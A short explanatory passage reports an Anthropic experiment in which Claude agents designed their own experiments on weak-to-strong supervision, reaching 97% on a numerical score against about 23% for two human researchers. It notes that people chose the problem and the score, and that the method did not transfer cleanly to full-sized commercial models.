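Agents have done far better on a safety problem with a numerical score. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. People still chose the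 problem and defined the score, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.
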